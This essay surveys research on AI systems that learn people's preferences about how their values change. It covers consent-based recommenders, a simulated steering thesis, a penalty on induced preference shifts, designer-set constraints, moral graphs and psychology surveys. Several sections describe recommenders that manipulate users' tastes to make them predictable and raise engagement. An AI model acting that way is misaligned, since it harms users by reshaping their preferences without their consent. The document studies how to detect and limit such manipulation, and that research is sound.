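In the Russian's case, weighting by connectedness favours whoever is choosing. At twenty-five he is most connected to the socialist and should sign the document, but at fifty he is most connected to the landowner and should try to revoke it. The weight for past sacrifices doesn't help the young man much, because the older man's estate came from an inheritance, not from anything the young man gave up. An AI that advised him at both ages would have to reverse its advice, and only the document would keep the earlier advice in effect. Carroll and colleagues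 raise the general problem that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

They also ask why a person's weights should be separate from his utility function, since what Bob wants now presumably already reflects how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later. This suggests that meta-preferences could inform the weights in Pettigrew's formula. When the young Russian calls his later self corrupted, he is in effect asking for that self to have a weight of zero, and a system could learn and use that request. But the older man could make the same request about the younger one, and the formula doesn't determine whose request sets the weights.

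Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead object that adding up a person's time-slices overlooks the practical unity that makes them one person rather than a series of moments. They argue that an AI should not target preferences but follow normative standards that fit its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

Such a standard could require the Russian's steward to explain to the young man what he is signing, and forbid it to try to change his politics in either direction. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful on similar grounds, since people manage to help friends whose values change even though they have no theory of how to do it. But whoever negotiates the standard would still have to decide whether the document binds him at forty-five, and would be deciding for every young idealist at once, including those who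 would later be grateful for a way out.

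## Has anyone built a system that uses preferences about change?

The closest anyone seems to have come to building a system that uses preferences about change is a simulation with artificial users and preferences. Most of the work so far concerns recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that such a system can't distinguish a welcome change in its users' tastes from manipulation unless it learns what they think of the change.

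### Asking before the change

Clicks are an ambiguous signal. If a woman watches more and more cooking videos, the recommender may have learned what she likes, her tastes may have changed for reasons unrelated to the recommender, or the recommender may have taught her to click on what it shows. It has an incentive to teach her this because predictable users raise its score.

Engineers had already proposed ways to remove this incentive. In one, the recommender serves the preferences the user would have had without it, as under the natural-shifts reward. In another, the training method stops the algorithm from using changes in her preferences as a means to its goal. Ashton and Franklin object that these proposals ignore whether she likes the change. Someone who discovers string quartets through a music app may be delighted with the new taste, even though the app caused it.

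They also distinguish wishing one didn't have a taste, as with a film that is a guilty pleasure, from wanting a different taste in the future. Their example of the second is one of the two authors, who dislikes mushrooms but wants to start liking them because he feels he is missing out. A recommender can fail him by pushing his tastes where he doesn't want them to go, or by recommending mushroom-free recipes forever, which traps him in a taste he would rather lose.

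They propose asking for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could first ask whether she was comfortable with that change. Film classification does something similar by warning people about a film's content before they see it. A recommender could also show her what it has inferred about her tastes. If it has inferred that she loves 1970s musicals and she says this is wrong, it can treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

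The comparison with film ratings is weaker than it looks, because a rating describes the film, while the consent question is about a video's effect on a particular viewer. A single video also changes most people very little. Someone whose politics shift over a thousand videos might have agreed to every change because each was too small to refuse, much as each version of Mahatma Armstrong approved of the next. So the question would have to be about how the whole feed is changing the viewer.

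Ashton and Franklin also point out that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then get her honest consent to other preference changes. They think meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences, because a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but won't change her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. Their paper is a short argument and includes no experiment.

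### Steering a simulated feed

A student at Radboud University tested a version of the idea in a thesis, *What do you want to want?* (2022). The thesis proposes "user-directed preference change", in which people correct the recommendations they get to fit the tastes they want to have.

The student ran the test in a free software package that Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues describe in *T-RECS* (2021). A researcher specifies users, items and an algorithm that connects them, then observes the results over many rounds. The package keeps each user's actual preferences separate from the algorithm's prediction of them, and the actual preferences can change with what the user consumes. Lucherini and colleagues built it partly because the evidence on recommenders was contradictory. Some researchers had found filter bubbles, in which people see only more of what they already like, and others had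 found almost none. Twelve of the fifteen earlier simulation studies they surveyed each used software built for that study alone, which made the results hard to compare.

The thesis adds meta-preferences to this setup. Its recommenders are content-based, meaning they match items' attributes to those a user seems to like. A simulated user can send corrective feedback that reflects what she wants her tastes to become, and the recommender uses this feedback when predicting her preferences. It then shows her items that partly suit the tastes she wants, and her actual tastes can shift toward those as she consumes the items.

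The student measured how much users' preferences changed and how well the changes matched their goals. The mechanism produced the changes users had asked for, but it also made the recommendations less accurate, and both the recommendations and the users' tastes became strongly homogeneous.

The success is weak evidence about real people, because if the simulation makes tastes follow consumption, steering what simulated users consume will steer their tastes. A real person who dislikes mushrooms might come to like them after fifty recipes, or might stop using the app. The loss of accuracy isn't obviously a fault, because a recommender that someone has asked to change her tastes will sometimes show her things she wouldn't choose today, which lowers its score on predicting today's choices.

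The homogeneity is the more interesting result because each user's goal concerned only their own tastes, while homogeneity is a property of the whole group. A system could respect everyone's preferences about change and still produce a world that few of them would have chosen. The thesis acknowledges that the method considers only individual satisfaction and doesn't claim that it solves the whole problem.

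### Penalising departures from a baseline

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to limit unwanted change without asking users anything. They used a baseline, an idea that came up again two years later when Micah Carroll and other colleagues compared the eight notions of alignment.

The method begins by forecasting how a user's preferences would change, which Ashton and Franklin's consent question would also require. The researchers assume that people are more likely to pick items they value more. They then train a neural network on records of what users saw and picked, so that it estimates the preferences that best explain each next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they have the recommender show items to a modelled user, add her simulated choice to her history, and repeat. They can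 then estimate how her preferences would develop under the new recommender without first exposing her to it.

Next, Carroll and colleagues need a way to recognise a bad change. They pick a few kinds of change that they somewhat trust, call them "safe shifts", and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. Ideally, a safe shift would be the way someone's preferences would develop if she could see all the available content and had full control over the process. Nobody can observe this, so they substitute the way preferences develop when a user's feed is random. They also use a cruder standard, the user's initial preferences.

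The recommender then learns to maximise three terms added together:

score = E[ value(x_t, u_t) + ν₁ × value(x_t, u_0) + ν₂ × value(x_t, u_t^random) ]

Here x_t is the item the user picks at step t, and value(x, u) is how much engagement item x gets from someone with preferences u. The three sets of preferences are her preferences at step t, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had by then with a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count, and the researchers gave all three terms equal weight.

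They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. A user's preference was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. They compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximise the next step, with recommenders that use reinforcement learning to plan for the long term. The table gives the average totals over 1,000 simulated users. (Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

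| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by gathering users in one spot on the circle. By users' initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing were worth roughly nothing. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. This is a drop of about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight expense, though a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. The large gain in the sum is less impressive because the penalised systems were trained to maximise that sum.

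In practice, a company would have only the neural network's estimates of how users change, so the researchers repeated the test with those. A penalised recommender that learned entirely from the network's simulated users still scored 15.52 by the true preferences, against 3.36 for one with no penalty. When the scores were also calculated from the network's estimates, the unpenalised recommender got 7.17, more than twice its true score. The estimates still ranked the two systems correctly, but they made the worse one look much less harmful than it was.

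The baseline takes the place of the user's own view, and in the simulation the two can be far apart. Users with a random feed drifted towards the region opposite the one where the recommenders were pushing people, so the "natural" course had nothing to do with anyone's goals. It is more awkward for the penalty that the researchers borrowed their model of how users change from an economic theory in which people *choose* their next preferences. A simulated user moves towards tastes that she expects to be easier to satisfy, and weighs this against her present ones. So in a sense these users chose the changes that the penalty treats as suspect. One could reply that the choice doesn't count as free, because a user bases her expectations on what the recommender has been showing her. That seems right to me, but it is an argument about whose endorsement counts, and the penalty can't settle it because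 it contains no information about endorsement.

The same gap affects the man who wants to like mushrooms. If a recommender helps him, the first term rewards it as his tastes improve, but the other two still score each recipe by the tastes he wants to leave behind (unless a random feed would have changed them too). Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that using it will penalise some harmless systems. They also say they designed the environment to give a recommender a reason to manipulate, which real settings may not always do. Ashton and Franklin thought that penalising the wrong kind of change was a promising idea but that random recommendations were a poor way to carry it out.

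### Limits that designers set

Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a more elaborate set of limits in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a January workshop on machine ethics. They model a person's preferences in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. All four can change as the person interacts with an AI. The AI should try to improve the person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, using only policies that meet five constraints.

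| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's layers of preference don't conflict too much over time |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, looking back at the end, isn't too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | The AI doesn't move the person's preferences too far from a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the person's preferences don't grow, on average |
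| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of the person's preferences, the more it keeps her options open |

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints "meta-preferences" and credit the term to Franklin and colleagues. Franklin and colleagues use it for a preference that a person has and others must find out, whereas Kanwal and Tran use it for a rule that a designer writes about which policies an AI may use. They acknowledge that their five rules are one possible set and reflect normative choices. The approach has some merit, because the rules don't depend on users' meta-preferences, so a recommender couldn't loosen them by corrupting those preferences.

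The formula for reflective endorsement is:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with τ when she looks back. D_refl is high if she can see a readily available change to τ that she would have preferred. The designer picks the tolerance, ε_refl. This condition is close to judging everything by the person's final reward function, so it also favours the old landowner over the young Russian. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a period instead, but use the fixed end point for simplicity.

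Bounded influence compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

sum over t of Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

E_π[θ_t] is the person's expected preferences at time t under the AI's policy, and d is a distance measure. So Δ(t) is the gap between these expected preferences and the ones she would have under the baseline. B limits the total gap over the period, and δ_max limits the gap at any one time.

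Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on speed, but their formula limits the size of the gap, however quickly it opened. Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss large changes. Suppose a news feed is equally likely to turn a moderate into a left-wing or right-wing radical. Her expected position is still in the middle, so Δ(t) is zero. Measuring the gap for each possible future and then averaging the gaps would fix this.

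The constraint also treats help and manipulation alike, which is harder to fix. Suppose that, without interference, the Russian's socialism would have a strength of 80 until he is forty-five and 0 from then until he dies at seventy-five. If a steward keeps it at 80 because he asked for that, the gap is 80 for thirty years, a total of 2,400. If the steward instead frightens him out of it at forty, the gap is 80 for five years, a total of 400. Any budget large enough to let the steward do what the young man wants would also allow what he dreads. Epistemic integrity would rule out the frightening tales if they were false, but it covers only errors of fact.

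Inner coherence has a similar weakness. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is in conflict with himself, and an AI could reduce the conflict by curing his craving or by persuading him to stop minding it. Kanwal and Tran clearly intend the cure, since they want practical choices to serve a person's deeper commitments. But the measures of conflict they suggest treat both sides of the conflict alike, so they would fall in either case.

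The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It leaves many important choices open, including how to represent the layers, which baseline to use and how strict the tolerances should be. For a teaching system, it suggests that the baseline might be what a human tutor would do. It acknowledges that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's existing course involves something like addiction or violence.

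### Asking other people which change is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected judgements about value change from real people. They wanted a target for training language models that didn't average people's values, because people's values improve as they learn and an average would cut off that learning. So they built a *moral graph*, a map in which arrows lead from one value to another that participants consider wiser.

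The system depends mostly on its definition of "wiser". A person considers one value wiser than another in some context if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. This might be because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one with other things that matter. Each step is judged by whether it improves on the last, so the definition doesn't require a moral theory of where the changes should end.

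Participants in the study picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one about the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how the chatbot should answer. If a participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked what she would pay attention to in a real choice, or about a time when she had lived by the value. It then wrote up the value as a card listing what she would pay attention to, which she could edit. In the end, 97% of participants had a card, including people who had begun with "Abortion is murder."

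GPT-4 also wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow to the graph. For instance, participants thought that helping someone put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints.

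The researchers recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. Their answers produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. It had only one small loop, so the judgements were almost entirely consistent about direction. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed people their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and another that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair place.

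That last figure is the closest this literature comes to showing people accepting a change in their own values, but it still falls some way short. Participants could agree that another value was fairly placed above theirs without wanting to adopt it, and nobody followed them to see whether they did. The arrows record what bystanders thought of a fictional character's change, although the definition of "wiser" is about the person who changes.

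GPT-4's role makes the figures harder to interpret. The researchers instructed it to write stories in which the move looks like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may say "yes" partly because the story is well told. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to show people the same pairs of values with the story running the other way. If people also agreed that the character in the reversed story had grown wiser, the arrows would mean very little.

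To find the best value for a context, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If participants think that value A is wiser than B, and that D is wiser than A, then D gets some credit from both judgements. To test this, the researchers looked at 60 conversations in which participants said that they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the ranking as more participants' judgements came in, although it slipped slightly in a simple vote count. They take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. The evidence is thin because it covers only one value on one question.

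Passing credit along a chain of approved steps is also how Mahatma Armstrong went wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues say their method assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from step to step, and that their evidence supports this for about one step. With 100 arrows among 85 values, the chains are probably short enough that this limit doesn't matter much. But the researchers also hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values and arrows, and that people could check each addition. If people checked each new arrow but never compared the new values with the original ones, they could go wrong in the same way as Mahatma Armstrong.

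Klingefjord and colleagues contrast their moral graph with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which they say treats people as black boxes whose wishes the AI has to simulate. Anyone can inspect a moral graph and trace a value back to the people who described it. One of the researchers tested the graph in a conversation with GPT-4 about a child who didn't want to take his medication. GPT-4 picked cards from the graph to suit each turn and used them to answer the parent's questions. When the paper was published, the researchers were still training a model on a larger graph and didn't know whether users would like it. The conversation therefore shows only that a chatbot can follow the graph, and it didn't involve anyone's values changing.

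### What users can already adjust

Some people already steer recommenders towards what they want to see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports interviews with 34 active users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Besides using direct feedback buttons, the users deliberately changed their ordinary behaviour to influence the algorithm, especially to get more varied or more relevant content. So a click may record what someone likes or may be an instruction, which adds to the ambiguity that Ashton and Franklin describe.

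Other researchers have given users more direct control. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a trial in which participants could change how a recommender ranked items and whether it learned from their history. They changed the settings 248 times, told the system not to recommend something at least 79 times, and gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.93 out of 5. They generally preferred personalised recommendations but liked being able to choose variety. *Tasteply* (2026), a prototype for a conference in November 2026, displays a user's tastes on a two-dimensional map. Lasting taste appears as a field covering the whole map, and situational tastes appear as points of attraction that the user can move or blend. Five people have tried it in an exploratory study.

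These controls let people say what they want to see, but not how they want to change. Someone might tell an app to stop showing cake because she is bored with it or because she wants to stop craving it, and the button records the same thing in both cases. In the second case, she would presumably want the app to keep cake away even when she searches for it. A user of *Tasteply* could place a point on the map where she would like her tastes to be, but the system would treat it as a taste she already has.

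Many people have no settled goal to enter, and current AI agents seem bad at helping them form one. *Beyond expert users* (2026) presents a shopping benchmark in which simulated users don't know at the start which product features they care about, and form an opinion about a feature only when the agent does something that prompts it. The benchmark makes this easy, since one action is always enough and users never forget or revise an opinion. Even so, frontier language models failed to help users develop their preferences. The task is also simpler than forming a goal for one's own values, because each user has a target product and can form opinions only about its features. A person deciding whether to become more generous has no such target to check the answer against.

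### Who supplies the preference about change?

These projects differ most in where the standard for a good change comes from.

| Work | Who supplies the standard | What the researchers tried |
|---|---|---|
| Ashton and Franklin | The user, who consents before the change | An argument only |
| *What do you want to want?* | Simulated users with goals for their own tastes | A simulation |
| Carroll and colleagues | Designers, who choose a baseline | A simulation |
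| Kanwal and Tran | Designers, who set the limits, and the person's final self | A formal proposal |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | A majority of participants, judging fictional people | A study of 500 people and a demonstration |
| *Beyond Centralization* and *Tasteply* | The user, but only about what to see now | Small trials with real users |

These systems would treat the man who dislikes mushrooms differently. Ashton and Franklin's recommender would ask him his goal and then serve him mushrooms. The thesis's simulated recommender would do the same if he had sent it his goal. Carroll and colleagues' system would not serve them. Kanwal and Tran's would help him until it reached its limit, whether or not he wanted more help. The moral graph would offer no guidance unless a majority of other people thought that someone who learned to like mushrooms had become wiser.

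For mushrooms, his own wishes seem clearly the right standard. The case for the other standards gets stronger as the change gets more serious. If a teenager asked a recommender to make him less squeamish about violence, a designer's limit or other people's judgement would be a useful check. But a system can't weigh his wish against such a check unless it has a record of the wish, and the projects with real participants didn't record such wishes.

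Researchers could test such a system with existing technology. They could ask volunteers how they would like their tastes to change, have a recommender pursue those goals for half of them, and ask everyone some months later whether their tastes had changed and whether they were glad. The forecasting method from Carroll and colleagues could warn of unwanted side effects, and comparing the two groups would show how much of the change the recommender had caused. The researchers would also learn which changes people ask for.

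## What do people say they want their values to become?

Psychologists have asked many thousands of people how they would like to change, though mostly about their personality traits and not their values. The two overlap, since someone who wants to become more compassionate wants other people's suffering to matter more to her. But someone who wants to be more outgoing may only want to enjoy parties. The surveys are still the best evidence of what people would tell a recommender like Ashton and Franklin's about how they want to change.

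### How many people want to change

Most of this research uses the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (low neuroticism). The psychologist Nathan Hudson, summarising earlier surveys, reported that about 85–95% of people want more of each trait, and Hudson (2018) adds that younger people are only slightly more likely to say so. But a 2016 study that Reynolds (2020) described for the British Psychological Society found that 78% wanted more of *at least one* trait, and *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) cites an average of 60% among young adults in many countries.

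These figures can't all measure the same thing, because the share of people who want more of at least one trait can't be smaller than the share who want more of a particular one. Question wording probably explains much of the gap. If a questionnaire lists a desirable trait and offers "more than I currently am" as an answer, many people will choose it, including some who would never have raised the subject. An AI that relied on short imagined questions, as Armstrong's would, could conclude that nearly everyone wants to change or that little more than half of people do, depending on how it asked.

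The form of the question mattered a lot in Gander and Wagner's own studies. They asked 2,792 German-speaking adults and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 "character strengths", positive traits such as kindness, honesty, bravery and hope. Participants rated how much they wanted each strength to change, from −2 (much less than now) to 2 (much more). On average, people in both samples wanted more of all 24.

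In the first study, 1,018 of the participants also had to choose one strength to work on during an eight-week training programme, from the five they most wanted to increase. If people had chosen evenly, each strength would have received about 4% of the choices.

| Strength | Share who chose to work on it |
|---|---|
| Self-regulation | 16% |
| Zest | 14% |
| Hope | 12% |
| Love | 10% |
| Honesty | 3% |
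| Kindness | 1% |
| Fairness | Less than 1% |
| Teamwork | Less than 1% |

When asked about kindness separately, people wanted to be kinder, but only about ten of the 1,018 chose kindness over everything else. Armstrong wanted the weight of a preference to reflect what a person would give up for it, so the choice is better evidence of weight than the rating. The choice is still imperfect evidence, because these people had signed up for a programme that promised to increase their well-being, and someone may want to be kinder without wanting to spend eight weeks on it.

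The studies also bear on Mahatma Armstrong, the character whose every improved version wants to be more compassionate still. For most strengths, people who had less of a strength wanted more of it, although the correlations were modest (−0.26 on average in the first study and −0.14 in the second). *Who in the world is trying to change their personality traits?*, by Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues, found a similar pattern among students in 56 countries, who tried to increase desirable traits they lacked. If people's wish to change weakens as they change, the people an AI helps will tend to reach a point where they want to stop.

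Spirituality was the exception, in that the more spiritual people were, the more spiritual they wanted to become. Gander and Wagner also review earlier research that found the same pattern for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. An AI that kept granting such wishes might never reach a stopping point. However, this evidence compares different people at one time, so it can't show how one person's wish develops as she changes.

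### Why people put moral change low on the list

Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They put the same questions to 958 people who knew the participants well. Participants had less desire to change morally relevant traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This remained true after the researchers allowed for how much of each trait people already had.

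People's wishes for moral change were also less closely related to their current traits. People who lacked discipline tended to want more of it, but this was less true of people who lacked honesty. So wanting little moral change is poor evidence that a person has nothing to improve.

The people who knew the participants wanted them to change in much the same ways as the participants themselves did, but less, and they too put moral traits lower. London Business School's *People don't prioritise morality* says that we want other people to be good but don't seem very interested in developing our own goodness. These results complicate that claim, since we may want strangers to be good and still prefer that a friend become less anxious. If an AI asked someone's friends how she should change, they would probably suggest a milder version of what she had already said.

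One explanation is that people already think they are good enough. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* reviews evidence that people consider moral traits especially descriptive of themselves, including a survey of 187,957 people in 11 European countries. Leach and Iyer (2023) suggest that the desire to improve can be weaker than people's wish to see themselves as consistent and good. But flattering self-ratings can't fully explain the difference, because Sun and Goodwin found that it remained when they controlled for trait levels.

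Gander and Wagner offer another explanation, that people want the changes that would make them happier. They measured how closely each strength was associated with moral character and with well-being. When they considered the two separately, people had less desire to increase the more moral strengths (a standardised effect of −0.14 in the first study and −0.09 in the second) and more desire to increase the strengths linked to well-being (0.23 and 0.11). When they considered all the attributes together, only the link to well-being still mattered in both studies. In the second study, the best predictor was whether the person thought the strength was good for well-being.

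This suggests that people don't avoid moral change as such, but expect to gain less from the moral strengths. The test is fairly weak because it compared only 24 strengths, and the more moral ones tended to have weaker links to well-being, which makes the two influences hard to separate. It also measured how moral a strength is indirectly, by correlating people's ratings of that strength in themselves with their ratings of their own moral character.

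In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, Sun and colleagues asked 1,818 people across two studies to describe one change that would make them more moral. According to PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023), participants were motivated more by benefits to themselves than by benefits to others. *What's in It for Me?* (2025) reports four preregistered UK studies, with 110 to 303 participants each, that compared explanations for why people are less interested in moral improvement than in other kinds. The results ruled out the idea that people think moral traits are harder to change, and supported the idea that people expect moral improvement to do less for their own well-being than other improvements would.

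A system that learns preferences about change would therefore need to learn the reasons for them. Suppose a woman doesn't want to become more honest because she thinks she would lose friends. Her reason combines a preference about friends with a belief about honesty that could be false. Another woman might not want to become more honest because she values tact more. Both would give the same answer on Sun and Goodwin's scale, but evidence about how honesty affects friendships should change only the first woman's answer.

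According to PsyPost, the researchers asked about changes people were motivated to make, not changes they were already trying to make. Someone may want to be more patient for years without working on it.

### Whether wishes predict change

There is some evidence that people's stated wishes to change are connected with what they go on to do, and the wishes would be worth little otherwise. Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional personality trait change*, ran two 16-week experiments. People who said at the start that they wanted more of a Big Five trait tended to report increases in that trait and in everyday behaviour typical of it. The researchers also tested two ways of helping people change. Training people to make implementation intentions, which are specific plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", helped them change in the way they wanted. The other method had no effect.

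The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, cautioned that the results relied on self-reports, that nobody knew how long the changes would last, and that something else, such as pressure from friends, might have caused both the wish and the change. Self-reports are a particular problem here because someone who has said she wants to be more organised has a reason to notice the days when she is.

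Later work suggests that acting on a wish to change matters more than having the wish. In *You Have to Follow through* (2018), Hudson followed 377 people for up to 16 weeks and found that those who more often behaved in ways typical of a trait they wanted grew more in that trait. Reading about change may not be enough. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), Wright, Krämer and colleagues cite a study from the same year that found no association between using self-help products and personality change over two years.

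People can also change without wanting to. *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation*, an article from Southern Methodist University, describes an experiment in which people did assigned tasks over several weeks. The tasks made them more conscientious whether or not they had chosen to work on that trait, but improved emotional stability only in those who had chosen to work on it.

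This makes it harder to use earlier wishes to recognise an endorsed revision. If roughly nine in ten people want to be more conscientious, almost every increase in conscientiousness will match an earlier wish, including increases that an employer produced by assigning tasks. The match shows that the person approved of the direction of the change, but not that she approved of how it happened. This difference matters to the religious believer who would accept losing her faith through study but not through a drug. Rare wishes are more informative. If someone wanted to be *less* agreeable and became so, the match is much less likely to be a coincidence.

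### How well people foresee change

The young Russian expected his ideals to fade, but most people seem to expect much less change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) recruited more than 19,000 adults, most of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness. They asked some people how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they would change over the next ten. They then compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, such as the predictions of 25-year-olds with the memories of 35-year-olds.

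In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. They also estimated the ratings they would have given ten years earlier or would give ten years later. At every age the researchers could analyse, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues found similar gaps for personality, among 7,519 people, and for preferences such as favourite food, among 7,130.

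"The End of History Illusion" argues that people underestimate how much their values and preferences will change, and that this costs them money. In a study of 170 people, some named their favourite band and said what they would pay now to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said what they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group offered $129 on average and the second $80.

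Older people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on participants' memories where they needed data on actual change. They did use such data in one comparison, which drew on 3,808 Americans who had completed a personality questionnaire twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely the two sets of answers agreed, with a higher number meaning less change.

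| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Actual answers about ten years apart | 0.52 |
| Present answers and remembered past answers | 0.51 |
| Present answers and predicted future answers | 0.65 |

People's memories of change match the actual change quite well, but their predictions don't. However, this comparison covers only personality, and the Americans completed a different questionnaire from the French sample. The paper doesn't check remembered changes in *values* against a record, so Jarrett's criticism still applies to the result that matters most here.

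The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a different objection, which the science writer Berreby explained on the website Big Think. Someone can consistently expect to change a great deal and still predict no change in each particular thing. Suppose a woman thinks tradition is equally likely to become two points more or two points less important to her over the next ten years. If a researcher asks what rating she will give in ten years, her best single answer is today's rating. The researcher records a predicted change of zero, and ten years later she has moved by two points. She would appear to have the illusion even though she knew exactly how changeable she was.

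This objection applies to the values study and also to the 0.65 in the table. Quoidbach and colleagues avoided it in one follow-up study by asking 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the past ten years and how much they expected to over the next ten. The gap remained. This is the best evidence for the illusion, but it concerns change in general and again relies on memory.

Some of the predictions may even be sensible, perhaps because people know how personality usually develops. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022), adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but didn't expect either trait to change over the next ten. This fits long-term research finding that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off.

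Wright and colleagues' study, published in July 2026, has much better data on actual change. They asked a representative sample of 887 people in the United States how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. They estimated the actual changes from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Participants' ratings matched the average changes reasonably well overall (a correlation of 0.59), but participants underestimated changes in all of the Big Five relative to other characteristics. They were rating people in general, and Wright and colleagues note that people usually expect others to change more than themselves.

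The surveys contain little about values. The closest item is the importance of religion, which changed less over a lifetime than any of the other 31 characteristics on one of the study's two measures. But the study tracked averages, which stay the same if one person loses her faith while another finds his. An AI would have to deal with the person who loses her faith.

Combining these averages with the wishes Hudson reports gives a rough picture of how often people change over their lives in the ways they say they want to. The changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from each other.

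| Trait | What most people say they want | Average change from age 15 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | More | +0.48 |
| Emotional stability | More | +0.40 |
| Agreeableness | More | +0.22 |
| Openness | More | −0.54 |
| Extraversion | More | −0.78 |

People say they want to become more organised, calmer, kinder, more open and more outgoing. With age, the average person does become more organised, calmer and kinder, but also less open and much less outgoing. Judged by those wishes, the last two changes look like drift, though an eighty-year-old who enjoys quiet evenings might disagree.

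### What an aversion to change is worth

Even if people underestimate how far their values will move, that doesn't make their aversion to change mistaken. Someone can predict a change accurately and still dread it, as the Russian does. The research is a reason to doubt people's predictions that they won't change, and this has three consequences for a system that learns their preferences.

A woman who never mentions worrying about losing her ideals may not care whether she loses them, or she may never have thought it possible. If Quoidbach and colleagues are right, the second explanation will often be correct, so a value-learning system shouldn't treat her silence as permission.

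Requests to make a present preference permanent need the opposite caution. The concert study suggests that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now. Someone who asks an AI to keep her political views the same for life may be asking because she can't imagine having other views, rather than because she has considered them and wants to avoid them. One way to find out would be to tell her how much people like her usually change, then ask again. If she still wants to keep her views the same, her answer deserves more weight. None of these studies tried this.

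Quoidbach and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that most people are reluctant to imagine changing their values because they consider those values admirable. If this is correct, people will feel much the same reluctance at 25 and at 45, even about quite different values. A system could then learn that a 25-year-old man wants to keep his values, but this would tell it little about whether those values deserve special weight, since he would probably feel the same about the values he holds at 45.

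### When choices break a person's own principles

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment that confronted people with conflicts between what they wanted and what they did, which questionnaires rarely do. Participants first said which principles they wanted their decisions to follow, such as transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C). They then chose between lotteries. Participants whose choices broke a principle they had accepted could revise either the choices or the principle. Many participants wanted to follow the principles, and many of those who had broken them changed their choices to fit.

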